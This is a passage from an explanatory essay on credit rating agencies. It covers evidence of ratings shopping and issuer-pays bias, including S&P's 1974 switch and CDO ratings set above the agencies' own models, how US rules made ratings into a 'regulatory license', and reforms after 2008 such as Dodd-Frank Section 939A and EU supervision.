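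Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed that ratings can be too high on average even when no agency is lenient. Suppose two agencies independently estimate how much of a pool deserves a triple-A rating. The right answer is 75%, and each agency is equally likely to arrive at 70%, 75% or 80%, so neither is biased. But if the bank hires whichever agency gives the higher figure, investors see only that figure, which averages 77.2%. For a more complex pool, where each agency is equally likely to arrive at 60%, 75% or 90%, the average is 81.7%.

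Investors could correct for this if they knew how many agencies the bank had asked, or they could insist on two ratings. If there are three agencies and a tranche needs a triple-A from two of them, the middle estimate decides its size. In this example, that estimate averages exactly 75%. Letting banks choose among agencies that make honest errors should therefore do little damage in a market where most securities carry two ratings, as most CDOs did.

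### The switch of 1974

For four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and the two agencies often rated the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Until S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average than S&P did. S&P's ratings then rose until the difference disappeared.

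The comparison with Moody's rules out many other explanations, because an improving economy or safer companies should have raised both agencies' ratings. S&P's ratings also rose only where the conflict of interest was strongest, which Jiang and colleagues identified in the published version of the study as bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. It lowered the issuer's borrowing cost by roughly 0.10 percentage points, saving $51,000 a year in 1974. The rise was much smaller than the later fall of CDOs from triple-A to junk.

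Alternatively, S&P's ratings may have become more accurate. Issuers who paid may have shared confidential information, which would matter most for weaker companies, and S&P may have been too strict before. But this makes it harder to explain why the change was concentrated among bonds with high fees, so some bias is still the more likely explanation. The study is the cleanest evidence that the source of payment can change a rating, but it covers ordinary bonds in a decade when banks had much less influence over the agencies.

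### CDO ratings above the agency's own model

For CDOs, researchers could compare the rating an agency gave with the one its model supported. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, collected one agency's data on 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. Their later work with Nickerson identifies the agency as S&P. They checked the agency's model against a simple simulation of their own. The two gave fairly similar estimates of how much of each CDO could be rated triple-A, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation between the model's estimate and the amount S&P actually rated triple-A was only 0.49.

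The analysts' adjustment, meaning the difference between the actual triple-A share and the share the model supported, was positive for 84% of the CDOs and averaged 12.1 percentage points. For the 20% of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model supported a triple-A share of 42.6% and the analysts added another 26.8 points. For the 20% with the highest results, they added almost nothing. The adjustments thus gave very different CDOs triple-A tranches of fairly similar size, which is odd if analysts were responding to each deal's particular strengths.

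Analysts do need some discretion, because a model can't capture everything about a deal's managers or legal terms. Griffin and Tang tested whether the managers' experience, insurance and other protections could explain the adjustments, and found that they could not. In the published version (2012), they reported that CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. One would expect the opposite if the analysts had seen real strengths. In 2008 the SEC complained that agencies made "out of model adjustments" without documenting the reasons (Bradshaw 2021, *Credit Rating Agencies*).

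The 2009 draft also reported that S&P departed from its own default standard for triple-A. Before April 2007, only 1.4% of the CDOs met that standard, and most met only the standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimated that if S&P had followed both its model and its standard, the triple-A tranches would have been rated BBB on average. They put the resulting difference in value at about $86 billion across the 916 CDOs.

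None of this establishes why the analysts were generous. A later study by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang comes closer, because it used both S&P's and Moody's inputs for 716 CDOs. For the same deal, the agencies' estimates of default probability differed by 30.3% on average, and their estimates of default correlation by 57.2%. Under a common model, these differences implied a 10.5% difference in the size of the triple-A tranche. Yet the agencies nearly always gave the same rating. Among CDO tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated triple-A, 96.3% by value were rated triple-A by both.

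The agencies agreed much more on ratings than on risks. When Moody's assumptions supported a triple-A tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P approved a tranche about 7% larger than its own model supported. When S&P's assumptions were more generous by the same amount, Moody's exceeded its model by 3.5%. The two agencies did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but a banker could tell one what the other had offered.

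The adjustments at both agencies predicted later downgrades. This is evidence against an innocent explanation that Griffin and colleagues considered, that analysts at both agencies had noticed the same good features the models left out. If they had, the adjusted CDOs should have performed well. After the CDOs were sold, the agency that had originally judged a CDO's contents riskier also cut its rating further, so each agency seems to have returned to the view it had set aside.

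These results favour catering over pure shopping. In a wider sample of 2,790 CDOs, those rated triple-A by both S&P and Moody's did worse than those rated triple-A by only one of them. If banks had only been choosing between honest agencies, the CDOs with two ratings should have been safer. Investors had accepted lower yields on them because they thought the second rating added safety.

The same evidence suggests that shared models don't fully explain why the agencies' ratings were alike. The agencies' inputs differed more than their ratings did, and competition for fees helped to bring the ratings closer together. A second opinion does not help much if the second agency is willing to move its rating towards the first agency's.

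### Single ratings and large issuers

Evidence of shopping is stronger for ordinary mortgage securities than for CDOs. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 30,499 tranches, most of them mortgage securities that CDOs from 2005 to 2007 held as collateral. After controlling for security type and year of issue, they found that tranches with a single rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008 than tranches with more. Among triple-A tranches, the difference was 13.8 points. This pattern would arise if some banks could find only one agency willing to give the rating they wanted.

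However, shopping of this kind could explain only a small part of the collapse, because about 6% of the tranches had a single rating and more than 80% had two or three. Tranches with one rating did worse only when the figures are adjusted for type and year. In the raw figures, 12.8% of them were downgraded, compared with 21.8% of those with three ratings. The data also stop before most of the downgrades of 2008.

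This result is compatible with the finding that CDOs with two ratings did worse, because the samples barely overlap. Only 35 of the tranches with a single rating in Benmelech and Dlugosz's data were parts of CDOs. It seems plausible that banks shopped for a single favourable rating on simpler securities but pressed both agencies to agree on ratings for CDOs, where investors expected two.

If agencies gave in to pressure from issuers, their biggest clients should have benefited most. *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2010) compared mortgage securities from large and small issuers between 2000 and 2006. Large issuers got triple-A ratings on a larger share of each deal. When the market fell, the prices of their securities fell further, mainly for those issued from 2004 to 2006. Large issuers' loans may have been worse in ways the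 agencies missed, but the agencies had still required their biggest clients to provide less protection against losses.

A companion paper, *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, adds that investors had demanded higher yields on large issuers' securities from the start, including the triple-A ones. Some buyers evidently suspected that these ratings were generous. Their suspicion reduced the harm to them but did not help anyone who relied on the letter grade alone, such as a saver in a fund that could buy only highly rated debt.

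### Did more competition help?

Legislators and regulators had long called for more competition among agencies because, in many industries, customers who receive a poor product can switch to a rival. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used Fitch's growth to test the effect of competition. It found that as Fitch became a serious competitor, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting default.

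Lucas described how this could happen in structured finance. Fitch had a weak reputation when new investors recapitalised it in 1989, and in his view it could offer only higher ratings and smaller cushions against loss. Banks then tried to get S&P or Moody's to match its terms. Competition served the banks, which chose the agency and wanted a high rating more than an accurate one.

Becker and Milbourn's finding is weaker evidence than the switch of 1974, because Fitch did not gain its clients at random and may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising for other reasons. With this difficulty in mind, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) took up the same question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. They contrasted the idea that competition creates pressure to inflate ratings with the older idea that agencies would not sacrifice their reputations. Fitch's own record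 also fits poorly with a simple story of declining ratings quality. Lucas blamed Fitch more than any other agency for encouraging ratings shopping, but found that its subprime ratings were the most accurate in 2007 and 2008, although they were still too high.

### The Justice Department's cases

In 2013 the US Justice Department sued S&P, alleging that concerns about market share, revenues and profits had led it to inflate its ratings. S&P settled in 2015 for $1.5 billion, according to Lucas. Moody's settled a similar case in 2017.

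Mandel's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2020), a defence of the issuer-pays model, gave a mild account of the S&P and Moody's settlements. He wrote that S&P's settlement focused on a small number of incidents in which the agency had not followed its internal procedures, and that Moody's agreed to follow its published procedures more closely. Neither case produced a finding of fraud. Mandel attributed this to insufficient evidence, but both cases settled before a court decided what the evidence proved, so the lack of a finding does not clear the agencies.

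Griffin and Tang found that S&P regularly went beyond its own model, so departures from procedure are unsurprising. The Justice Department's central claim was about motive, which these departures don't reveal. An analyst might ignore a procedure to keep a client, or because the procedure seemed wrong for the deal.

### The case that payment was not decisive

Lucas argued that the agencies would have performed badly whoever paid them. His evidence comes from the two years after June 2007, when banks almost stopped issuing subprime mortgage bonds. They had issued $509 billion in 2006, but only $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and practically none after that. S&P therefore had no new subprime fees to win by rating generously, and it had a reputation to repair.

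S&P's ratings nevertheless stayed high for a long time. In April 2008, analysts at UBS expected 292 of the 400 bonds behind a set of market indices to lose at least some principal. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 investment grade, including 24 rated triple-A. In July 2008, UBS predicted that 257 bonds would lose all their principal, and all of them eventually did. When UBS made that prediction, S&P rated 39 of them investment grade. S&P did not cut a senior triple-A tranche of one CDO to a distressed rating until 11 months after UBS had predicted severe losses on it.

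Lucas worked for UBS for part of this period and had also worked for Moody's, and he was comparing UBS's forecasts with the work of a Moody's competitor. But market prices implied an outlook as bad as UBS's forecasts, and the predictions of total loss came true, so the comparison is hard to dismiss as partisan.

A fairer objection is that S&P had other reasons to delay downgrades. Investors who already held the securities did not want them downgraded. Agencies also try to keep ratings stable, because many users dislike a rating that changes with every piece of news. Each downgrade also meant admitting that the original rating had been wrong. S&P might also have feared losing other business from the same banks. Lucas thought this unlikely, because many investors required S&P's ratings and the banks had by then given up on subprime securities.

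The slow downgrades therefore suggest that poor analysis was part of the problem, but they can't rule out bias in the original ratings. An agency could have rated generously in 2006 to win a fee and still been slow to downgrade in 2008 because its analysis was poor. Lucas thought issuer payment had also contributed to the poor analysis. For decades, he argued, it had let S&P make money without being good at credit analysis, so S&P lost the skill and could not recover it when it was needed.

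Mandel defended the agencies differently, arguing that it was reasonable to judge them on relative risk because they could not foresee how bad the housing market would become. He looked at the mortgage securities and CDOs that Moody's and S&P had rated by 2006 and found that those with higher ratings defaulted less over the following ten years.

This is a weak test for tranches, because the senior tranche of a deal takes losses last and so always does at least as well as the ones beneath it. An agency that knew nothing about mortgages could rank the tranches within each deal correctly by copying the order of payment. Deciding whether the senior tranche deserved the same rating as the safest companies was harder, and the agencies mostly failed at it.

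Mandel made a stronger case that multiple ratings protect investors. He pointed out that most bond buyers want more than one rating and demand higher yields when a security has only one. This fits the evidence on ordinary mortgage securities fairly well, but not the evidence on CDOs, where investors paid extra for a second rating and got no extra safety.

He also argued that investors, if they paid for ratings, would have biases of their own. They would want cautious ratings before they buy, because these lower the price, and slow downgrades afterwards. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found some support for this. Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which suits investors who want more income but must hold highly rated debt. Griffin and colleagues cited other research that found Egan-Jones's ratings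 were better than those of agencies paid by issuers. Having investors pay may reduce the bias, but the agency would still have an interest in the result.

### How much of the error payment explains

CDOs of BBB subprime securities commonly had a triple-A share of 75% and a cushion of 25% beneath it. If such a CDO lost 65% of its value, as the CDOs that Cordell and colleagues studied did overall, the cushion would disappear and the triple-A holders would lose about 53% of their money. Without the 12 percentage points that the adjustments that Griffin and Tang studied added to the triple-A share on average, that share would be 63% and the cushion 37%, but the holders would still lose about 44%.

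On this estimate, if analysts had followed their model exactly, they would have prevented about a sixth of the percentage loss on triple-A CDO tranches. The share could be larger, because Griffin and Tang's average covers many kinds of CDO and some adjustments were more than twice the average. It could also be smaller, since not every adjustment was a favour to a client. Even the BBB rating that Griffin and Tang thought the tranches deserved would have been far too high for securities that lost around half their value. The mistaken assumptions about house prices and default correlation account for most of the remaining loss.

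The two causes are difficult to separate completely, because payment could also influence the assumptions. An agency that doubled its assumed default correlations in 2005 would have approved smaller triple-A tranches than its rivals and lost deals to them. It would have given up income immediately in return for a better reputation years later. Agencies therefore had a financial reason to keep an optimistic model, even if nobody ordered their analysts to keep it.

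The estimate also takes the number of CDOs as given, but some deals would not have been worth building with smaller triple-A tranches. The fifth of CDOs for which S&P's model supported a triple-A share of only 42.6% might not have been built if the analysts had not been more generous than the model.

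## What changed when ratings were written into law?

An investor who distrusts a rating can ignore it, unless a rule makes the rating a condition for holding the security. American regulators began writing such rules in the 1930s. By 2008, ratings helped determine what banks, insurers, brokers and money market funds could own and how much capital they needed. The rules guaranteed the agencies a market even if their ratings were poor, and made many holders react to a downgrade at the same time.

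### From rating manuals to the NRSRO

Federal Reserve examiners started using bond ratings in 1930 to judge the portfolios of member banks. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, the legal scholar Frank Partnoy (1999) dated the first formal rule to 1931. That year the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let them record bonds rated BBB or higher at cost. They had to write off part of the value of any bonds rated lower.

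In February 1936 the Comptroller went further, prohibiting banks from buying bonds that were "distinctly and predominantly speculative". Banks had to identify these bonds using "recognized rating manuals", and in doubtful cases they needed the support of at least two. The ban covered more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bonds. Bankers protested that ratings described past performance and that the rule would give banks a false sense of security. In a speech that May, the Comptroller replied that bank directors remained responsible for their banks' investments and that he did not intend to delegate this responsibility to the rating services. In practice, though, dealers could almost never sell a bank a bond rated below BBB, whatever the bank's directors thought of it.

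Until then, the agencies had rated bonds only after companies issued them. Companies now wanted a rating beforehand, because banks could not buy bonds with a low one.

In 1975, the SEC took the next big step by revising its net capital rule, which requires brokers to keep a cushion of liquid assets. To calculate the cushion, a broker deducts a percentage, called a haircut, from the market value of each security it holds. With a 10% haircut, a $100 bond counts as $90. The new rule allowed smaller haircuts on highly rated securities. According to the CPI Antitrust Chronicle (2012), the SEC worried that "recognized rating manuals" was too vague for this purpose. Without a stricter definition, anyone could have set up an agency and sold triple-A ratings. The SEC therefore created a new legal status, the nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO), and only an NRSRO's ratings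 counted under the rule.

The rule did not define "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO). SEC staff decided each application separately, giving most weight to whether the main users of ratings already considered the agency credible. This test was hard for newcomers because investors had less use for ratings that did not count under the rules. The British agency IBCA, known for its bank ratings, sought full recognition from 1988 until 1997 and then decided to merge with Fitch. White (2009) testified to the Senate that regulators had given the agencies' judgments "the force of law" and that NRSRO status had become a barrier to entry.

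State insurance regulators and federal pension rules also came to rely on ratings. In 1984 Congress made it easier for banks, insurers and pension funds to hold mortgage securities that had no government-backed guarantee, if at least one NRSRO had given the securities one of its top two ratings. When Partnoy searched a legal database in the late 1990s, he found more than 1,000 references to NRSROs in securities regulation alone.

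### How a limit changed what money market funds bought

Money market funds show most clearly what such a rule can do. In the late 1980s they kept about half of their assets in commercial paper, which is short-term company debt. From 1991 the SEC limited paper with the second-highest rating to 5% of a fund's assets, with no more than 1% in any one issuer of such paper. According to a study by two Federal Reserve economists, Leland Crabbe and Mitchell Post, which Partnoy summarised, the funds' holdings of such paper fell from $24.7 billion in the second half of 1989, or 8.2% of their assets, to $23 million by December 1991.

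Issuers of second-tier paper had to offer higher yields to attract lenders. The extra yield over top-rated paper rose from 0.21 percentage points in June 1990 to 0.47 points in February 1991. An increase like that would normally bring some buyers back, but the funds could not take advantage of it.

The rule accounts for only part of the decline. The funds' holdings had already dropped to $13.8 billion in the first half of 1990, before the SEC proposed the limits that July. A recession was beginning, and several issuers of commercial paper had defaulted despite high ratings, so fund managers had other reasons to be careful. But caution alone would probably not have reduced the holdings almost to zero.

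### How a triple-A rating saved capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. The basic requirement was 8% of a bank's assets, after the bank had multiplied each asset by a risk weight:

capital = 8% × risk weight × amount held

Ordinary home mortgages had a risk weight of 50%, so a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of them. In November 2001 the Federal Reserve (2001) and the other American bank regulators announced a rule that based the weights for securitisations on their credit ratings. The weight for triple-A securities was 20%, as in an earlier proposal (OCC 1997). A bank could therefore cut its required capital from $4 to $1.60 by exchanging $100 of mortgages for $100 of triple-A securities made from similar mortgages.

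Suppose a bank earns $1 a year on $100 of mortgages after paying for its funding, and only 50 cents on $100 of triple-A securities. The mortgages return 25% on the $4 of capital they require, while the securities return 31% on their $1.60. The bank would do better with the securities, because it could hold $250 of them with the same $4 of capital.

A lower requirement made sense if the rating was right, but a bank with only the minimum capital, $1.60 per $100 of securities, would use it all up if the securities lost 1.6% of their value. Ospina and Uhlig found that triple-A mortgage securities lost an average of 2.3% up to 2013. Senior triple-A CDO tranches lost 55%, about 34 times the capital that the rule required.

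The regulators wanted to encourage securitisation without encouraging risk-taking, according to a policy brief from the Mercatus Center. Stephen Matteo Miller, a researcher there, argued that the rule may have led the largest securitising banks to keep more of the highly rated tranches, some of which later got into trouble (Mercatus Center). This would help to explain why Citigroup kept so many CDO tranches. It explains less well why UBS, a Swiss bank, and Merrill Lynch, an investment bank, made the same mistake, because the American rule for commercial banks did not apply to either group as a whole.

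Basel II, an agreement that bank supervisors from the main economies reached in 2004, extended the use of ratings to ordinary company loans. Under its standardised approach, loans to companies rated AA− or higher had a weight of 20%, and loans to those rated below BB− had a weight of 150%. Loans to unrated companies generally had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed less capital to lend to a weak company if it had no rating than if it was rated below BB−. Banks with their supervisor's approval could use their own models instead.

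Basel II probably contributed little to the mortgage boom, since European banks started to apply it only in 2007 and 2008 and American banks started later. Its timing was still unfortunate, because supervisors were expanding their use of ratings just as the agencies were downgrading thousands of mortgage securities.

### The "regulatory license"

Partnoy argued in 1999 that these rules had changed what the agencies sold. An agency that sells only information needs a reputation for accuracy. Once a rating also reduces a bank's capital requirement or lets a fund buy a bond, the agency is selling what he called a "regulatory license". In later testimony to the SEC, he compared it to a driver's license (Partnoy (2009), in *Statement of Professor Frank Partnoy*).

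He explained the argument with an imaginary company that grades meat. At first, shoppers pay for its grades only because they are accurate. Then the government decides that people may buy only Grade A meat, and it approves a few companies to award the grade. Shoppers now need the grade whether they trust it or not. The company can give Grade A to meat full of fat and filler, as long as the government does not withdraw its approval. It can also charge more, because few other companies are allowed to award the grade.

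Thomas McGuire, a senior executive at Moody's, made a similar complaint in 1995 about rules that required insurers to hold more capital against low-rated bonds. He said that if an agency relaxed its standards, the agency and the banker collected their fees, the issuer sold its debt, and the insurer got a high yield without the extra capital charge. The agency would not lose credibility, he said, "because there is no one to be misled".

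Partnoy supported the theory with history. Ratings became more common after the rules of the 1930s and those of the 1970s, but he saw no sign that they had become more informative. In Europe, where few rules required ratings, companies often did without them, and S&P rated only 35 British companies in 1989. He also said that the agencies began charging issuers when the new American rules arrived, and he considered this direct evidence. But the dates do not fit this very well. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, years before the SEC's rule, and S&P started in 1974, after the SEC had proposed the rule but before it took effect.

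The rules probably made buyers less careful about ratings, but buyers probably still cared whether the ratings were true. If they had wanted only the legal benefit, we would expect them to have known that the securities were risky and to have protected themselves. Some investors did doubt large issuers' securities, but the banks that lost the most on CDOs had believed their tranches were safe.

### When it pays to stop investigating

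*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models the problem formally, with an agency whose ratings both inform investors and bring legal benefits. A simplified example illustrates the central trade-off.

Suppose an agency has 100 possible clients, 60 of them sound and 40 weak, and investigating each one costs $20,000. A sound issuer will pay $100,000 for a triple-A rating that investors believe, because the rating lets it borrow more cheaply. If the agency investigates everyone and rates only the sound issuers triple-A, it collects $6 million and spends $2 million, leaving $4 million. If it rates everyone triple-A without investigating, investors learn nothing from the rating and no issuer will pay for it, so the agency makes more money by investigating.

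Then a new rule gives every triple-A security legal benefits worth $150,000, so issuers will pay that much more for the rating. If the agency investigates, it collects $250,000 from each of the 60 sound issuers and keeps $13 million after costs. If it instead gives all 100 issuers a triple-A without investigating, it collects $150,000 from each and keeps $15 million. It now earns more by not investigating, even though investors know that the ratings contain no information.

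In this example, the agency stops investigating once the legal benefit exceeds $100,000. If the securities are complicated and each investigation costs $35,000, that threshold falls to $62,500.

Opp and colleagues concluded that rules favouring highly rated securities always increase the number of such securities. A modest legal advantage for these securities can make ratings either more or less informative, but if the advantage is large enough, the agency prefers to inflate its ratings and stops gathering information.

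In practice, the agencies still employed analysts and ran their own models, and they gave a triple-A to less than 1% of corporate bonds, although many of the same rules applied to those bonds. The theoretical model allows for such differences because its results depend on how complex the assets are and on the mix of good and bad issuers. It is therefore more persuasive as an explanation of why the agencies spent too little on understanding mortgage pools than as a description of an industry that had stopped trying.

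### What a recognised rating was worth

The law's contribution to a rating's value is usually hard to measure, because a company with a better rating normally pays a lower yield on its bonds but is also normally safer. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found a case in which only the legal status of the ratings changed. In February 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth agency, the Canadian firm Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), which had already been rating some of the same companies as the other three. Investors could read DBRS's ratings before then, but they did not count under the SEC's rules.

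Kisgen and Strahan compared bond yields before and after the decision. When the DBRS rating differed from a company's other ratings, yields moved toward the level the DBRS rating implied. If DBRS rated a company one notch higher than the others did (BBB+ instead of BBB, for example), the company's cost of borrowing fell by 0.39 percentage points. On $100 million of debt, that saves $390,000 a year.

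The effect on yields came mainly from cases in which DBRS gave the better rating. This fits the legal explanation, because an extra high rating can help a bond qualify under a rule, while an extra low one often makes no difference. If investors had instead begun to trust DBRS more because they took the SEC's decision as a sign that it was a good agency, a low DBRS rating should have raised a company's yield about as much as a high one lowered it. The result applies to company bonds, and the legal value of a triple-A on a mortgage security could have been larger or smaller.

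### What happened on the way down

Default risk increases gradually as a borrower weakens, but the consequences of a rating often change all at once. A bond that falls from BBB− to BB+ is only slightly riskier, yet a fund limited to investment-grade bonds must sell it, or at least stop buying it. If many funds have the same limit, they sell together, and the remaining buyers can demand a discount that has little to do with the bond's risk.

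Higher capital charges had a similar effect on holders who were allowed to keep the security. Under the 2001 rule for banks, a cut from triple-A to BB raised the risk weight from 20% to 200%, so the capital needed for $100 of the security rose from $1.60 to $16. The bank had to find the extra $14.40 while the security was losing value and other banks were also short of capital. It could sell the security instead, which pushed prices down further.

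Private contracts contained rating cut-offs too. In 1999, Partnoy described swaps in which the collateral each party had to provide could depend on its credit rating. Suppose a company has $10 billion in cash and must provide $4 billion in collateral if its rating falls by one notch and another $8 billion if it falls by a second. The first downgrade leaves it with $6 billion, which weakens it and gives the agency a reason to downgrade it again. If that happens, the company can't meet the second demand, and the first downgrade has helped to cause the failure it was meant to warn about.

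Something like this happened to AIG. Because it had a high credit rating, buyers of its credit default swaps on CDOs trusted it to pay and asked for little collateral at first. The contracts required AIG to provide collateral if the CDOs lost value, and more if the agencies cut AIG's rating. It had already handed over billions of dollars by the time all three agencies downgraded it on September 15, 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The downgrades entitled AIG's counterparties to billions more, which AIG could not raise. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

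AIG's losses began with the CDOs, and regulators had not directly imposed the collateral terms, which were in private contracts. Capital rules still mattered, because most of the protection AIG had sold, by face value, went to banks, mainly in Europe, that bought it to reduce their capital requirements. Partnoy argued in 2009 that dependence on ratings had spread from regulation into contracts and investment guidelines. That seems plausible, although lenders would have needed some measure of a borrower's health in their contracts even if regulators had never used ratings.

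### Little liability for a bad rating

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, accountants and other experts whose work appears in the registration documents for a public sale of securities in the United States can be liable for false statements in that work. An SEC rule exempted NRSROs from this liability, so the status that gave an agency's ratings legal force also protected the agency if those ratings were misleading.

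Investors could still sue for fraud, but the agencies argued that ratings were opinions and that the First Amendment protected them as it protects a newspaper's editorials. In 1995 a Colorado school district sued Moody's, alleging that the agency had published an unfavourable opinion of the district's bonds to punish it for not hiring Moody's. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999 on First Amendment grounds. Partnoy wrote that year that plaintiffs in such cases had generally done badly.

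S&P told users not to rely on its ratings when investing, even though federal rules required many of them to do so. The SEC had little control over the quality of the ratings. In 2006, Congress gave the SEC power to supervise NRSROs but prohibited it from regulating how they arrived at their ratings.

Partnoy told the SEC in 2009 that agencies should face the same liability as bankers, accountants and lawyers for fraud, recklessness or negligence. The case for this is strongest for CDOs, where the agencies went well beyond commenting on a finished product and told banks how to structure a deal to get the rating the banks wanted. But even a careful agency will give high ratings to some bonds that later default. If it risked a lawsuit over each one, it might give low ratings to be safe or refuse to rate new kinds of security. Liability would also have done little about an error that nearly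 everyone shared, because an agency could have defended its house-price assumptions as normal for the time.

### Would another measure have been better?

A regulator who wants banks to hold more capital against riskier assets needs a way to measure risk. A single capital requirement for all assets would give rating agencies no special power, but it would encourage banks to buy the riskiest assets, since these pay more and would need no extra capital. When the SEC asked in 2008 about removing ratings from its rules, 79% of the investors, issuers and others who responded opposed the idea. Many of them had built procedures around ratings, so their opposition is only limited evidence that ratings worked well.

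Partnoy's preferred substitute for ratings was the credit spread, the extra yield a bond pays over a comparable bond with no default risk. No single firm sets it, so no firm could sell it as a license. Regulators might limit a money market fund to bonds with an average spread of up to 0.75 percentage points, measured over 30 to 90 days to smooth out sudden movements. For insurers, he suggested keeping the existing capital charges but basing them on ranges of spreads instead of ratings.

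| Rating | Capital factor per $100 of bonds | Credit spread Partnoy proposed instead |
|---|---|---|
| A− or higher | $0.30 | up to 1 percentage point |
| BBB | $1.00 | 1 to 2 points |
| BB | $2.00 | 2 to 4 points |
| B | $4.50 | 4 to 10 points |
| CCC to C | $10.00 | 10 to 20 points |
| In default | $30.00 | 20 points or more |

Spreads reacted to the subprime crisis much sooner than ratings did. But a rule based on spreads would not have prevented much in 2006. Investors were then accepting yields on triple-A mortgage securities only slightly above those on government bonds, so the rule would have treated the securities as safe. In a panic, spreads can also rise sharply on sound bonds because nobody wants to buy, and the rule would then force funds to sell those bonds too. Averaging spreads over time would only delay the sales. Many CDO tranches rarely traded, so someone would have had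 to estimate their spreads, probably with a model like the agencies'.

Basel II allowed banks to use their own models to calculate how much capital they had to hold, although banks benefit from a low answer. Those models might at least have varied more than the ratings of three agencies, but such models had not protected Citigroup, Merrill Lynch or UBS from large losses.

White proposed ending the legal force of ratings and letting investors decide whom to trust, since most bond buyers are institutions with professional staff. Partnoy also thought this would be best, but he told the SEC in 2009 that it was unlikely to happen soon. In the meantime, he wanted an independent board to oversee the agencies and encourage the use of substitutes for ratings. In 2010, Congress went further than he had expected and ordered federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules.

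## What happened when regulators tried to repair or replace the ratings?

Reformers after 2008 made the most progress in removing ratings from the law and the least in changing who pays for them. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate most securities. The one important exception is in American insurance, where regulators have bought their own loss estimates for mortgage securities since 2009, using one firm for each type of security. This arrangement is the closest precedent for a public body that commissions a single assessment on which everyone must rely.

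### Taking ratings out of federal rules

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gave federal agencies a year to review every rule that relied on credit ratings. They then had to replace the ratings with another standard of creditworthiness. Most took longer, and the SEC didn't remove ratings from its money market fund rule until 2015.

A national bank may now buy a bond if it concludes the issuer has adequate capacity to pay. It can consult a rating but must also do its own analysis. For securitisations, bank regulators replaced ratings with a formula. The formula starts from the capital a bank would need if it held the underlying loans directly, then adjusts for the share of loans in arrears and for the losses the lower tranches can absorb.

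Rating agencies cannot sell a bank a more favorable result under this formula, but the formula leaves out much of what makes one loan riskier than another. In 2006, it could have given a new pool of subprime loans the same result as a pool of much better loans, because few of the subprime borrowers had fallen behind on their payments yet.

Section 939A applied only to federal rules. Pension funds and other investors kept limits based on ratings in their own policies, lenders kept them in contracts, and the states kept them in insurance regulation. The agencies therefore lost much of their legal role in banking without losing many customers.

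### Unpaid ratings and a neutral board

The SEC tried to discourage rating shopping in 2009 by amending its rule 17g-5. A bank that gives data on a new structured security to the agency it hires must now make the same data available to other NRSROs through a password-protected website. The SEC hoped that agencies the bank had passed over would publish their own ratings, so investors would learn if those agencies took a stricter view.

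Agencies published very few of these unsolicited ratings. An agency that rates a complex security without being hired has to pay its analysts but earns no fee, and it may annoy a bank whose business it wants. The rule added to the cost by requiring an agency that looked at the data for ten or more securities in a year to rate at least a tenth of them. Some agencies instead published critical comments on deals that rivals had rated, which was cheaper.

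In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a more radical change, proposed by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. A board overseen by the SEC would have chosen the agency that gave each structured security its first rating. The issuer would still have paid and could have bought further ratings, but an agency could no longer have won the first assignment by being lenient.

The final Dodd-Frank Act told the SEC to study the idea before acting on it. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC never set up the board. Critics had argued that investors might treat the board's choice as a government endorsement, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve.

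They also doubted that a board could tell which agencies were good. This seems the most serious objection, because defaults take years to appear. A board that judged the agencies on their records in early 2006 would have found little wrong with any of them. Random assignment would have avoided that problem and removed much of the pressure to please banks, but it would not have changed the assumptions about house prices that all three agencies shared.

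### Registration, liability and rotation in Europe

The European Union began to require agencies to register in 2009. Since 2011 a single supervisor, the European Securities and Markets Authority, has overseen them. It can inspect their procedures and has fined all three of the largest agencies, though never much more than €5 million. Like the SEC, it is not allowed to tell an agency what rating to give.

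A 2013 law let investors and issuers claim damages from an agency that broke the European rules intentionally or through gross negligence, but claims have been rare. An investor must show that the breach affected the rating and that it was reasonable to rely on the rating.

In the United States, the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act repealed the rule that had protected NRSROs from claims over registration documents, and the agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include their ratings in those documents. SEC rules required the documents to disclose the ratings of many asset-backed securities, so public sales of those securities could not go ahead. The SEC's staff waived the disclosure requirement almost immediately and later extended the waiver indefinitely. The agencies could defeat the reform by withholding their consent because the market still depended on them.

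The European Commission had also wanted issuers to change agencies regularly, in most cases every three years. The 2013 law kept this requirement only for re-securitisations, such as CDOs made from tranches of mortgage securities, and set the limit at four years. Banks had almost stopped issuing these by then, so rotation has hardly been tried. Rotation would also have been difficult with only three large agencies.

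Lawmakers in the United States and the EU hoped new agencies would take business from the established ones. In 2025, Moody's, S&P and Fitch still held more than 90% of both markets.

### How insurance regulators bought their own estimates

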